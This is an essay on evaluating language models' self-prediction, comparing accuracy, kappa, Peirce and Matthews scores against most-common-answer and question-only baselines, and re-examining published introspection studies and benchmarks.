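Whether the model's predictions are useful depends on how much worse a missed change is than a false alarm. Compared with always predicting "no change", the model misses 30 fewer changes but raises 70 more false alarms, so it does better if a missed change is more than 2⅓ times as bad as a false alarm. It does better than always predicting "change" if a missed change is less than 44 times as bad. The developer in the previous section considered it 30 times as bad. With 1 penalty point for each false alarm and 30 for each missed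 change, the model's mistakes add up to 670 points, compared with 950 for always predicting "change" and 1,500 for always predicting "no change".

Peirce's score is also a skill ratio, with the mistakes weighted so that the two constant guesses are equally bad. In this example, that means treating a missed change as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Each constant guess then gets 950 penalty points. The model gets 450, or 53% fewer, which matches its Peirce score of 0.53.

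Accuracy is therefore too strict a test of whether the predictions carry information about particular questions. A positive kappa, Peirce score or Matthews correlation is enough to show this, if there are enough items to rule out luck. Skill based on accuracy suits the more practical question of whether someone would make fewer mistakes by relying on the model's yes/no answers than by always assuming the most common outcome.

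### When the scores rank predictors differently

The scores may agree on whether a predictor has any information but disagree on which of two predictors has more. Below are five predictors for the same 1,000 edits, including the model above.

| Predicts "change" | Right about | Accuracy | Kappa | Matthews | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 times | – | 95.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 times | 18 | 96.6% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
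| 50 times | 20 | 94.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100 times | 30 | 91.0% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 300 times | 48 | 74.6% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Peirce's score ranks the four predictors that ever predict a change in the opposite order to accuracy and kappa. A missed change lowers the score by 1/50 and a false alarm by only 1/950, so it favours predictors that predict changes often. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that the score tends towards the hit rate when the event is rare. The last predictor finds 48 of the 50 changes, but 84% of its alarms are false. Its predictions may be fine for choosing which edits a person should check, but they would be a poor basis for telling a user that a particular edit will change the answer.

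For such reasons, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer the Matthews correlation. They consider a classifier that finds 99% of the positive cases and correctly rejects 95% of the negative ones in a very unbalanced dataset. If a model predicted changes in its own answers that well, and one edit in a thousand changed its answer, its balanced accuracy would be 0.97. But 98% of the changes it predicted would not happen, and its Matthews correlation would be only 0.14. They show that the Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of Peirce's score and a second difference, which is how often the event follows a "yes" prediction minus how often it follows a "no". The correlation is therefore high only if both are high. In the example of 1,000 edits, the second difference is 30% − 2.2%, or 0.28.

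The argument for Peirce's score is that it doesn't depend on how common the event is. Chicco and colleagues accept this, and add that the share of positive cases in a test set is often arbitrary. This applies to prompt edits, since the experimenter chooses them. Suppose half the edits had changed the answer, and the model's hit and false-alarm rates had stayed at 60% and 7.4%. Its accuracy would then be 76%, which is 26 points above the baseline instead of 4 points below it. Kappa would rise from 0.36 to 0.53 and the Matthews correlation from 0.38 to 0.56, while Peirce's score would stay at 0.53.

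Peirce's score or balanced accuracy is therefore the better choice for comparing models whose answers change at different rates. The comparison assumes that the hit rate and false-alarm rate don't depend on the mix of edits. They might well depend on it, because edits that change the answer half the time are probably more blatant, and their effects may be easier to predict.

Two rates and the share of positive cases together describe the whole table, so any single score loses information, as Chicco and colleagues say of all the scores they compare. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen made a similar point about Finley's critics in 1893. By Murphy's account, he thought expressing the worth of a forecast in one number was almost as impossible as doing so for a person or a nation. He recommended showing what happened after each kind of forecast. For the model in the example, that means reporting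 that the answer changed in 30% of the cases where it predicted a change and in 2.2% of the others. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate whichever score suits their question.

### Objections to kappa

Kappa has drawn more criticism than the other scores, mostly from people who use it to measure agreement between two human raters. The best-known complaint is that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this as a paradox. It arises when one answer dominates, because the agreement expected by chance is then so high that raters can't exceed it by much. Kappa can even be negative, as in one scenario in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. If 5 of 100 edits changed a model's answer and the model predicted changes only for 5 other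 edits, its accuracy would be 90% and its kappa −0.05.

For human raters this can be unfair. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two raters may often give the common answer because they correctly recognize that most cases are of that kind, and kappa gives them no credit for this expertise. In self-prediction, though, the correction is meant to withhold that credit. The model with 90% accuracy was wrong every time it predicted "change" and missed every real change, so a kappa just below zero fairly describes its ability to predict the effect of particular edits.

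Some proposed replacements have the opposite fault. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* finds that two of them, Gwet's AC1 and the B-statistic, stay close to raw agreement when nearly all the agreement is on one answer. In the example of 1,000 edits, always predicting "no change" uses no information about individual edits but gets an almost perfect AC1 of 0.95, higher than the 0.90 for the model that finds 30 of the 50 changes. Another alternative, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, sets chance at 1/k, so it has all the problems of uniform chance.

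The choice of score depends on the question, as in *Digital Tooth Colour Acquisition* (2026), a dental study that compares two devices for measuring tooth shade. Their readings matched exactly on a quarter of the teeth, but kappa was close to zero because most teeth fell within a narrow range of light shades. The study argues that it would be wrong to conclude that the devices agreed no better than chance, and recommends reporting several coefficients. That advice is sensible if a dentist wants to know how often the two devices will give the same shade. But if most teeth have similar shades, the devices would often match even when measuring different people's teeth. The near-zero kappa is informative if the question is whether one device's reading of a particular tooth helps to predict the other's. Self-prediction tests address the same kind of question.

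Kappa's chance level is the accuracy expected from giving the same predictions in a random order, which need not be how the model made them. Another objection to kappa is that this idea of chance is unrealistic, since nobody rates patients by drawing answers at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports a related complaint by Gwet that the expected agreement is calculated from all the ratings, including those that reflect knowledge. For example, if a model perfectly predicts which 5% of edits change its answer, its expected accuracy is 90.5% even though none of its predictions was a guess, but its kappa is still 1.

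A more serious problem is that, on unbalanced data, a worse classifier can get a higher kappa, and kappa then disagrees with the Matthews correlation (Delgado and Tibau, 2019, *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*).

Kappa and the Matthews correlation rank two of the five predictors in the table differently. Kappa is slightly higher for the predictor with 50 alarms, 20 of them right, than for the one with 100 alarms, 30 of them right (0.37 against 0.36), while the Matthews correlation is slightly higher for the second (0.38 against 0.37). The two scores are equal when a predictor raises the alarm as often as the event occurs, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. Kappa therefore penalizes a model for misjudging how often its answer changes. This is reasonable if the claim is that the model can predict how often its answer changes, but unhelpful if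 the claim is only that it can distinguish edits that change its answer from those that don't.

Verbal labels for kappa are also unreliable. On the Landis and Koch scale, which *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* uses, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". The example model's kappa is "fair" when 5% of edits change its answer and "moderate" when half do, even though its hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases.

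All of these scores can still mislead when different types of question are pooled. In the earlier example of loops and refusals, each with a 90/10 split, a predictor that always says "yes" to loops and "no" to refusals has a pooled kappa of 0.80, though it makes a constant guess within each type. Calculating the expected accuracy e separately for each type and then averaging it fixes this. In the example, the average is 90%, and kappa falls to zero. Averaging e also works for small groups, where separate scores often don't exist. If 5% of edits change the answer, about three in four groups of five edits will contain no change, which leaves their hit rate undefined.

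### Scoring stated rates

Many tests ask the model for a rate, such as how likely an edit is to change its answer. Zeng and colleagues score these replies as 1 − (r − g)², where r is the model's stated rate and g is the measured rate. A model that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so it earns at least 0.75 on every question. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 0.6 chance that its answer would match the answer key, but none of its five answers did. It scored 0.64, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by answering 0.5.

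The best fixed reply is the mean of the measured rates, which scores 1 minus their variance. Any other fixed reply scores lower by its squared distance from the mean. If the experimenter runs each prompt once, every measured rate is 0 or 1. If 5% of cases show a change, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the best fixed reply scores 0.9525.

Asking a model for rates can reveal information that yes/no accuracy hides. Suppose the model in the example answered 30% for the 100 edits it singled out and 2.2% for the rest. It would score 0.9594 and beat the fixed reply by 0.007. As a ratio, this is 0.007 / 0.0475, or about 0.15, the square of its Matthews correlation. With the same information, the model scores above the baseline instead of 4 points below it on yes/no accuracy, provided it can state the rates accurately.

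The margins are so small that formatting errors can outweigh them. Zeng and colleagues score an unreadable reply as 0. If a model always stated the mean rate but 5% of its replies were unreadable, it would lose about 0.048, as much as a perfect predictor could gain over stating the mean rate.

Blandfort and Pawar instead use correlation, which is the covariance of the stated and measured rates divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is undefined for a constant reply, so they set that score to zero. A model that states 2%, 4% and 6% when the true rates are 20%, 40% and 60% gets a perfect correlation of +1, though under squared error it scores 0.12 below the fixed reply. Correlation is therefore suited to testing whether a model knows in which situations it is more likely to misbehave, but squared error is better for testing whether it knows how often.

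Blandfort and Pawar also report the average absolute error and the average signed error, which would show the understatement in this example. Absolute error needs its own baseline, because the fixed reply that minimizes it is the median, not the mean. If a model's rate of misbehavior is zero in most situations, the median is zero, and the best fixed reply is to deny ever misbehaving.

### Why high baselines count for little in an average

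Accuracy can't exceed 1, so skill measured as accuracy minus the baseline b can't exceed 1 − b. A perfect predictor scores 0.05 on a task with a 95% baseline, while a predictor that is right 60% of the time scores 0.10 on a task with a 50% baseline. Mediocre predictions on the second task can therefore raise a model's average score more than perfect predictions on the first.

For stated rates, the limit is the variance, which is at most 0.25 for numbers between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues average nine tasks. Four use squared error and have this limit of 0.25, one is a yes/no task with a limit of 0.5, two have three options and a limit of 0.67, and two have a baseline of zero and a limit of 1. A perfect predictor could therefore average at most 0.54, even if its answers were split as evenly as possible. Zeng and colleagues compare their best model's +0.147 with a ceiling of +1, which no model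 could reach.

Dividing by 1 − b gives every perfect predictor a score of 1, but it makes the score unstable when the baseline is high. With 100 items and a baseline of 98%, each additional mistake lowers the score by 0.5, and the lowest possible score is −49. One such task could dominate an average across tasks. At a baseline of 100%, the score is undefined.

A more stable option is to average the differences first, then divide by the average of 1 − b across the tasks. A perfect predictor still scores 1, and no single small denominator can distort the result. Tasks with high baselines still get little weight, but this is partly justified, because if only 2 of 100 answers differ from the usual one, the task offers only two chances to show that the model can predict such answers.

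## What happens to published results when they are held against the most common answer?

Binder and colleagues' method required a model to beat the most-common-answer baseline. Nearly all of their models failed this test before training, and some kinds of prediction still failed it afterwards.

The experimenters fine-tuned four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) to predict their own behaviour. Each model first responded to prompts from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries and sequences of colours to continue, dilemmas about wealth and about power, and multiple-choice science questions. The experimenters then extracted properties of the responses and trained each model to answer about 30,000 questions about those properties without writing out its reasoning.

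The test covered the same properties as training but used six other datasets, including sequences of animals, dilemmas about short-term gain and MMLU, a large set of exam questions. A model that had learned to give the second letter of the country it would name now had to give the second letter of the animal it would name. This makes it harder to match the baseline by repeating a memorized answer, because the most common second letter among the countries a model names may not be the most common among the animals.

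GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B reached 48.5% and GPT-4 49.6%. These averages are hard to interpret on their own because they combine properties with two possible answers, such as whether a number is even, and properties with thousands, such as the third word of a reply. An accuracy of 49% would be poor for a property with two answers but very good for one with thousands. The charts mark each baseline with a star, but the text doesn't give the baseline figures, so readers can only estimate the margins by eye.

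According to the main text, the models roughly matched the baseline before training, but the appendix shows that they mostly fell below it, with only GPT-4o barely above it.

Some of that shortfall may have come from refusals. The untrained models gave no usable reply to about half of the questions, while a fixed guess always gives an answer. A model that answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right scores 40%, less than a fixed guess that scores 45%. Part of GPT-4o's 17-point gain may also have come from learning to answer at all. Counting refusals as errors is sensible, since otherwise a model could raise its score by answering only the easy questions. But it would help to publish the share of usable replies as well, and the accuracy and baseline on those replies alone.

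Binder and colleagues calculated separate baselines for the untrained and trained models because training had changed the models' behavior. They also repeated a later experiment on resampled test items to check that the models hadn't simply become more predictable.

One of their results has no such comparison. They asked whether a model could predict how its answers would vary when its choice of words was more random, using 1,000 prompts with 20 samples each. For the second letter of animal names, training reduced the average gap between Llama 70B's predicted and measured probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. The natural baseline would be a predictor that gives the same overall letter shares for every prompt.

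### What the average leaves out

Even after training, GPT-4o beat the baseline on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its output.

Six more properties never entered the average. In early experiments Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict:

- the name of the main character in a story they would write
- how many words they would respond with
- whether their review of a film would be positive, negative or neutral
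- whether an opinion mentioned in the prompt would sway their answer
- whether they would change their answer if the user asked "Are you sure?"
- whether their answer to a question would be correct

The experimenters dropped these properties because most models failed to beat the most common answer on them. They mainly wanted to know whether a model predicts itself better than another model does, and they couldn't study that with properties that no model could predict. That is a fair reason, but it means that 49.4% is an average over properties chosen partly because models could predict them.

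Their explanation is that these properties depend on too much text. A model that predicts itself by simulating its reply internally only has to simulate the first word or two to predict whether the reply starts with a vowel. To predict whether a film review will be favourable, it might have to simulate most of the review, and it can't do that without writing anything down.

This fits the first three items on the list better than the last three. In the published examples, the two questions about being swayed concern multiple-choice answers, which are one letter long. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, as Binder and colleagues point out. To predict whether an opinion will sway it, a model has to compare the answers it would give with and without the opinion. Models seem able to learn this. After training on the "Are you sure?" question, Llama 70B scored 74.5% against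 a baseline of 50%, though another model predicted Llama's behavior just as well.

Some of the failures may also reflect the baseline more than the models. The length question offered three answers: 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, and more than 20. One prompt asked for a short paragraph explaining photosynthesis, which will almost always take more than 20 words. If 97% of a model's replies are that long, always guessing "more than 20" scores 97%. To beat that score, the model has to predict some of the few short replies correctly and mistake even fewer long replies for short ones. A model that could predict the length of every reply to within ten words might still do no better than the fixed guess.

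A failure on the character's name would be more informative. There are thousands of possible names, so a fixed guess does well only if the model often gives the same one, and such a model could do equally well by predicting its most common name every time.

### Nine tasks and their baselines

Zeng and colleagues apply the comparison more widely, to 18 models and nine tasks. Their prompts come from four public datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises), WildGuardTest (harmful and harmless requests) and BBQ (questions designed to reveal social bias). They draw 25 prompts from each dataset in each of five runs. For every task, they subtract the score of a fixed guess, which they call a dummy predictor, from the model's score.

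The table gives the dummy predictor for each task and the resulting skill of three open models that had no training in self-prediction.

| What the model predicts | Dummy predictor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an edit to the prompt changes its answer | More common of yes and no | −0.107 | −0.068 | +0.082 |
| How likely an edit is to change its answer | Average measured rate | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.048 |
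| How likely its answer is to be correct | Average accuracy | −0.048 | −0.028 | +0.012 |
| How confident it said it was when it answered | Average stated confidence | −0.261 | −0.081 | −0.222 |
| How likely its output is to have a given feature | Average measured rate | −0.116 | +0.050 | −0.103 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | Best fixed letter (A, B or C) | −0.058 | +0.073 | +0.055 |
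| Which of three parts of the prompt affects its answer most | Best fixed letter (A, B or C) | −0.026 | +0.030 | +0.032 |
| Its full output | None (zero) | +0.174 | +0.489 | +0.341 |
| An edit that would change its answer | None (zero) | +0.492 | +0.572 | +0.570 |
| **Average of all nine** | | −0.007 | +0.108 | +0.080 |
| **Average of the first seven** | | −0.104 | −0.013 | −0.027 |

On the seven tasks with a nonzero baseline, all three models do worse on average than a predictor that always gives the most common answer. Two of the models appear to have some skill when the average includes all nine tasks, but only because the baseline is zero on the last two.

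Qwen3-8B's deficit (−0.013) is small enough to be an artefact of choosing each fixed guess from the test answers. With about 100 items per run, this choice could lower the seven-task average by roughly 0.02 at most, which is too little to explain Llama's −0.104.

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest skill on the leaderboard, +0.147. If it did as well as Qwen3-8B on the last two tasks, its average skill over the other seven would be about +0.04.

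Llama's worst result is on recalling its own confidence. A skill of −0.261 means that its average squared error was at least 0.26, about what it would get if it were off by half the scale on every question. Unreadable replies, which count as an error of 1, probably explain much of this. The dummy predictor does well on this task if a model reports nearly the same confidence on every question, because the average is then always close to the right answer.

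### How the rankings change

Subtracting the baseline can change which of two models scores higher. Zeng and colleagues compare three models with their pretrained versions, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each baseline below is the raw score minus the skill.

| Model | Raw score | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.702 | 0.594 | +0.108 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.653 | 0.576 | +0.077 |
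| Qwen3.5-4B, pretrained version | 0.591 | 0.627 | −0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.586 | about 0.593 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained version | 0.539 | 0.576 | −0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained version | 0.337 | 0.596 | −0.259 |

The pretrained version of Qwen3.5-4B has a slightly higher raw score than Llama-3.1-8B but lower skill, because its own behaviour was easier to guess. The two pretrained Qwen models differ by 0.052 in raw score but are practically equal in skill. The pretrained versions often fail to answer in the required format, so Zeng and colleagues don't treat these figures as a clean measure of such models' self-knowledge.

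Bigger models don't reliably have more skill. Llama-3.3-70B has a skill of +0.056, about half that of Qwen3-8B, a model roughly a ninth the size. On the yes/no question about edits, some small and mid-sized models have more skill than several of the strongest ones. One possible reason is that edits rarely change a strong model's answers, which raises the baseline and leaves the model little room to beat it.

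The strongest models' raw scores look less impressive when compared with the score of a fixed guess. Zeng and colleagues report averages for six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from a check on the wording of their questions. The average on the yes/no task was 0.756. A model with that score beats a constant "no" only if edits change more than 24% of its answers. When the models predicted how often a feature, such as a particular programming construct, appears in their output, the average was 0.767. A constant reply of 0.5 earns at least 0.75 on such questions, so the models beat it by at most 0.017 on average.

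The choice of tasks also affects the results. In Zeng and colleagues' tenth task, a model estimates the gap in probability between its two most likely answers to a multiple-choice question, or names the second most likely. The task requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they ran it on only seven open models. Its baseline is between about 0.55 and 0.68. Adding it lowered the average skill of all seven, and GPT-OSS-20B dropped from fourth place to sixth. If the ten tasks have equal weight, drops of this size imply that all seven models scored below the dummy predictor on the tenth, some only slightly.

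### What training adds

Zeng and colleagues also trained the three models in the first table on a mixture of self-prediction tasks, using prompts from other datasets. Average skill over the nine tasks rose from −0.007 to +0.092 for Llama, from +0.108 to +0.120 for Qwen and from +0.080 to +0.127 for GPT-OSS.

Without the two zero-baseline tasks, the averages after training are 0.000, −0.002 and −0.001. On average, then, training raised all three models to the level of the dummy predictors but no higher. Each average combines tasks above zero with tasks below it, so this doesn't mean that the models had learned to imitate a dummy predictor on each task. Llama, for example, ended at +0.112 on choosing between three edits and −0.097 on recalling its confidence. The models also couldn't simply have copied the test's base rates from their training examples, because the experimenters had adjusted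 the mix of answers in those examples. In Llama's examples of the yes/no task, the split was 42.5% to 57.5%.

Much of the improvement came from better formatting. Zeng and colleagues split the gain in raw score between more replies being readable and the readable replies being more accurate. Accuracy accounted for 88% of Qwen's gain, which was the smallest, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's.

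Choosing between three edits is the only one of the seven tasks on which all three trained models have clearly positive skill (+0.112, +0.111 and +0.074). It also has an unusually weak baseline. The experimenters shuffle the edits, so the letters A, B and C carry no information about them, and always answering "B" is little better than picking at random. A stronger baseline would rank the edits by how often each one changes the model's answers and always choose the highest-ranked of the three, without using any information about the particular question. Until someone tests that baseline, the positive skill may reflect only a general tendency to pick the kinds of edit that often change answers.

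### Predicting one's own correctness

A model that is right 90% of the time can predict before every question that it will answer correctly, and 90% of those predictions will be true. That 90% is the most-common-answer baseline, and it rises as models improve. A very capable model can therefore score well at predicting its own correctness without ever identifying a question it will get wrong.

The same problem arises when a model is asked for a probability. If a model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its squared-error score is 0.91 out of 1, but its replies don't distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. Binder and colleagues cite several studies in which models learned to state well-calibrated confidence in their answers. Because a model can be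 well calibrated without any skill at making this distinction, such results need to be read together with a measure of whether confidence is higher on the questions the model gets right.

In Zeng and colleagues' version of the task, the model sees the correct answer and estimates the probability that its own answer would match. The baseline is a constant estimate equal to the model's average accuracy. Before training, only one of the three models beat this baseline, by 0.012. After training on this task alone, all three scored below it, by 0.015, 0.006 and 0.029.

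The six frontier models averaged 0.789 on this task, or 0.759 when the experimenters hid the correct answer. But a model that is right more than 70% of the time would score at least 0.79 by stating its average accuracy for every question. Frontier models very probably exceed 70% on school maths problems and short programming exercises, which make up half of the prompts.

The same baseline applies if the model acts on its prediction instead of stating it. Suppose a model has to answer a hundred questions and may hand any of them to a teammate. Alone, it would get 90 right, while the teammate has a 70% chance of getting each question right.

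| What the model does | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answers everything itself | 90 |
| Hands over 20 questions at random | 86 |
| Hands over 20 questions, 5 of which it would have got wrong | 89 |
| Hands over 20 questions, 8 of which it would have got wrong | 92 |

In the third row, the model would have got a quarter of the questions it handed over wrong, compared with a tenth of all questions. Its choices therefore reflect some self-knowledge, and it does better than if it handed over questions at random. It still does worse than a model that never delegates, because handing over a question helps only if the model's chance of getting it wrong is above the teammate's 30%. An experimenter who looked only at the team's score would conclude that the model had no self-knowledge, and one who looked only at its accuracy on the questions it kept (75 out of 80) would overestimate its self-knowledge.

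### A benchmark without the baseline

Introspect-Bench, which Naphade and colleagues published in March 2026, has four tasks with 796 items in total. They report raw scores for ten models and compare the models with one another, but give no most-common-answer baseline in the main text or in the appendix's task details. The last column below shows what the design implies about how a fixed guess would score.

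| Task | Scores of the ten models | Fixed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the k-th word of its own reply | 38% to 60% | Depends on how often the model repeats a word in that position |
| Predict its choice in an ethical dilemma after written reasoning | 54% to 70% | Depends on how the model's choices are spread |
| Identify which version of a prompt produced its reply | 36% to 61% | 20% with five versions, 33% with three |
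| Guess a secret word from clues it wrote earlier | 91% to 99% | Close to zero if the words differ |

To rule out success by standard answers, Naphade and colleagues chose open-ended tasks and checked that different models respond to them differently. But the baseline depends on how much one model's answers vary from question to question, not on how much models differ from one another. If one model began every story with "In" and another with "The", they would always disagree, but a fixed guess for each model would still predict its first word perfectly.

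This is a real possibility on the first task, where the prompts ask for creative writing. The main text gives k as 1 to 10, but according to the appendix, the evaluation used only the first three words. Opening words are probably more repetitive than later ones. The instructions also use the word "The" to illustrate the required format, so a model that copied the example would sometimes be right.

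On the third task, even uniform chance is uncertain, because the main text describes five options (the original question and four paraphrases) while the prompt in the appendix lists three. Chance is therefore either 20% or about 33%. Most of the models scored between 36% and 47%, which is well above 20%, but the lowest of these scores is only about three points above 33%. If the right option appeared in some positions more often than others, always choosing the most common position would have scored above uniform chance.

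The dilemmas do come with a baseline. Naphade and colleagues ask the model what probability it would give each option after reasoning at length, and compare these predictions with the probabilities it gives when it answers immediately. This baseline is more demanding than a fixed guess in one respect, because it can change with the question. In GPT-5.2, the predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their own long-term behaviour.

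Their measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If asking for a prediction makes the model more cautious, its predictions could therefore look better than its immediate answers without containing any information about what it will decide. Suppose that a model gives option A a probability of 90% after reasoning, but its immediate answer gave A only 5%. The divergence is about 2.4, while a predictor that always assigns 50/50 gets about 0.37. Scoring a constant 50/50, and the model's average probabilities, on the same dilemmas would show whether caution alone explains the result.

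Subtracting a baseline could also change which model ranks first. Grok 4.1 Fast averages 66.94% across the four tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B averages 66.69%. If a fixed guess scored just over one percentage point higher on Grok than on Llama in one task, and the same on the other three, subtracting the baselines would put Llama ahead.

In the secret-word task, by contrast, a fixed guess would score almost nothing, so every model beats it by more than 90 points. This margin is weak evidence of self-prediction, because good clues are meant to be solvable, and anyone who reads them has a fair chance of finding the word without knowing anything about the model that wrote them.

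## How much could be predicted from the question alone?

If a model predicts its own answers more accurately than it would by always guessing the most common one, its predictions must vary with the question. But someone who has never used the model might do nearly as well by reading the prompts. If the model predicts itself with 85% accuracy and that person scores 80%, only the 5-point difference is evidence that the model used information the prompts don't reveal.

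A question-only baseline estimates how well someone who sees only the question could predict the model's answer. The easiest version to build is a classifier trained on the text. The experimenter records what the model did on several hundred prompts, fits a simple statistical rule that predicts this behavior from features such as the words in each prompt, and scores the rule on new prompts. For prompt edits, the features might include the kind of edit and the length of the prompt. One fixed guess for each type of question is a very crude classifier of this sort, with the type as its only feature.

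Another option is a probe, a small classifier trained on numbers taken from inside the model. A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same wherever the word appears. Later layers combine information from different words to produce further lists of numbers, the model's activations. A probe that gets only the embeddings has information about which words the prompt contains, but none about how the later layers process them. Its predictions are not based entirely on the question, since the embeddings come from the model and may reflect, for instance, how common a word was in its training text.

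The experimenter can also ask the model the underlying question without mentioning the model's own behaviour. This comparison measures whether asking the model about itself adds anything to asking it about the subject. It doesn't measure what an outsider could predict, because it uses the whole model.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used a task whose answers seem impossible to guess from the question, because they depend on the model's own activations. They gave models short sentences describing acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations and reduced the average to a single number by measuring how far it lay along a chosen direction. They labelled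 sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. The two labels were therefore about equally common, so always guessing the same one would score about 50%.

In a new conversation, the model read labelled sentences and had to label another one. The instructions described the label as a score for the model's "brain" activation. Accuracy rose well above 50% as the number of examples grew. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some of their own activations.

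The directions included the one that best separated acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Anyone reading the examples could work out whether 1 usually meant "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and label the new sentence accordingly, without knowing that the labels were related to activations.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the moral labels before finding the direction. The new direction was arbitrary, but they still calculated the target labels from the model's activations, so a model with full access to those activations could have predicted the targets perfectly. Accuracy fell close to the majority baseline in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and in a Qwen model.

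That result alone doesn't rule out a limited kind of introspection. Li and colleagues had already found that models report some directions much better than others, and do better when a direction is meaningful or activations vary a lot along it. They would therefore expect a model to do badly on an arbitrary direction even if it could monitor a meaningful one.

The second control is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues had also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using the moral labels. For the first of these directions, Singh and colleagues trained probes on each sentence's average input embedding. They used 100 to 400 labelled examples and compared the probes with models shown the same number. The probes matched or beat the models, even though averaging discards word order. Other directions gave similar results. Singh and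 colleagues conclude that the original results don't demonstrate privileged access.

Li and colleagues also asked models to change their activations, for example by writing a sentence that would earn a given label. A model could do this just by writing about something kind. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed that option by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the experimenters gave the model a score calculated from its activations, without telling it how they calculated the score. A reader of the conversation could not tell what the score measured. In one set of results, the models' activations drifted towards positive sentiment whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, negative sentiment or nothing at all. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small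 and inconsistent. Controlling an activation may well be harder than reporting it, so these results are weak evidence about whether models can report their activations.

### How strongly does the model encode a false answer?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measure a less obvious property, belief dominance, in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They tell a model something false, such as that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX (Nissan did), and then ask who manufactured it. They measure how strongly the model's activations encode "Nissan" and "Fiat" while it reasons about its answer. To do this, they insert each activation into a separate run, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the model goes on to mention the name. A name's belief dominance is the share of activations that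 produce it.

The experimenters sorted these values into low, medium and high. They showed the model 30 labelled questions, ten from each class, and asked it to label 810 others. Its accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.54, which they compared with 0.33 for guessing each class equally often.

Their test set was unbalanced, so they also report macro-F1, a score that gives the three classes equal weight. The models scored 0.40 to 0.46, against 0.17 to 0.24 for always naming the most common class. This comparison favors the models, because a constant guess gets no credit for two of the three classes. Guessing at random, with equal odds for each class, would score about 0.32. A constant guess can reach a macro-F1 of 0.24 only if its class makes up about 56% of the items, so in at least one of the four cases, always naming the most common class would have had higher plain accuracy than the model.

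Singh and colleagues used 900 of these questions to train and test probes that received only the input embeddings of two names. One probe received the subject of the question and the false answer ("Infiniti QX" and "Fiat"), and the other received the true and false answers ("Nissan" and "Fiat"). Neither received the rest of the prompt, including whether it attributed the false claim to an encyclopedia or to an anonymous Reddit post. The researchers randomly split the questions into equal training and test sets 15 times, and balanced each training set by repeating items from the rarer classes. They scored the probes on test sets with the original class proportions and on balanced ones.

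| Test set | Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Natural | Probe: subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Natural | Probe: true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | Constant guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
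| Balanced | The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Balanced | Probe: subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | Probe: true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

On the balanced test sets, both models beat the constant guess by 6 to 14 points, so their predictions carry some information about particular questions. But the probes beat the models in every column, sometimes by a small margin. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes pick up simple properties such as how often a name appears in text, which affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how easily a prompt can sway it.

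The comparison is not quite even, because the probes learned from 450 questions and the models from 30. A probe trained on only 30 might have done worse than the models. The table still shows that the two names contain enough information to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on this task doesn't require access to internal states.

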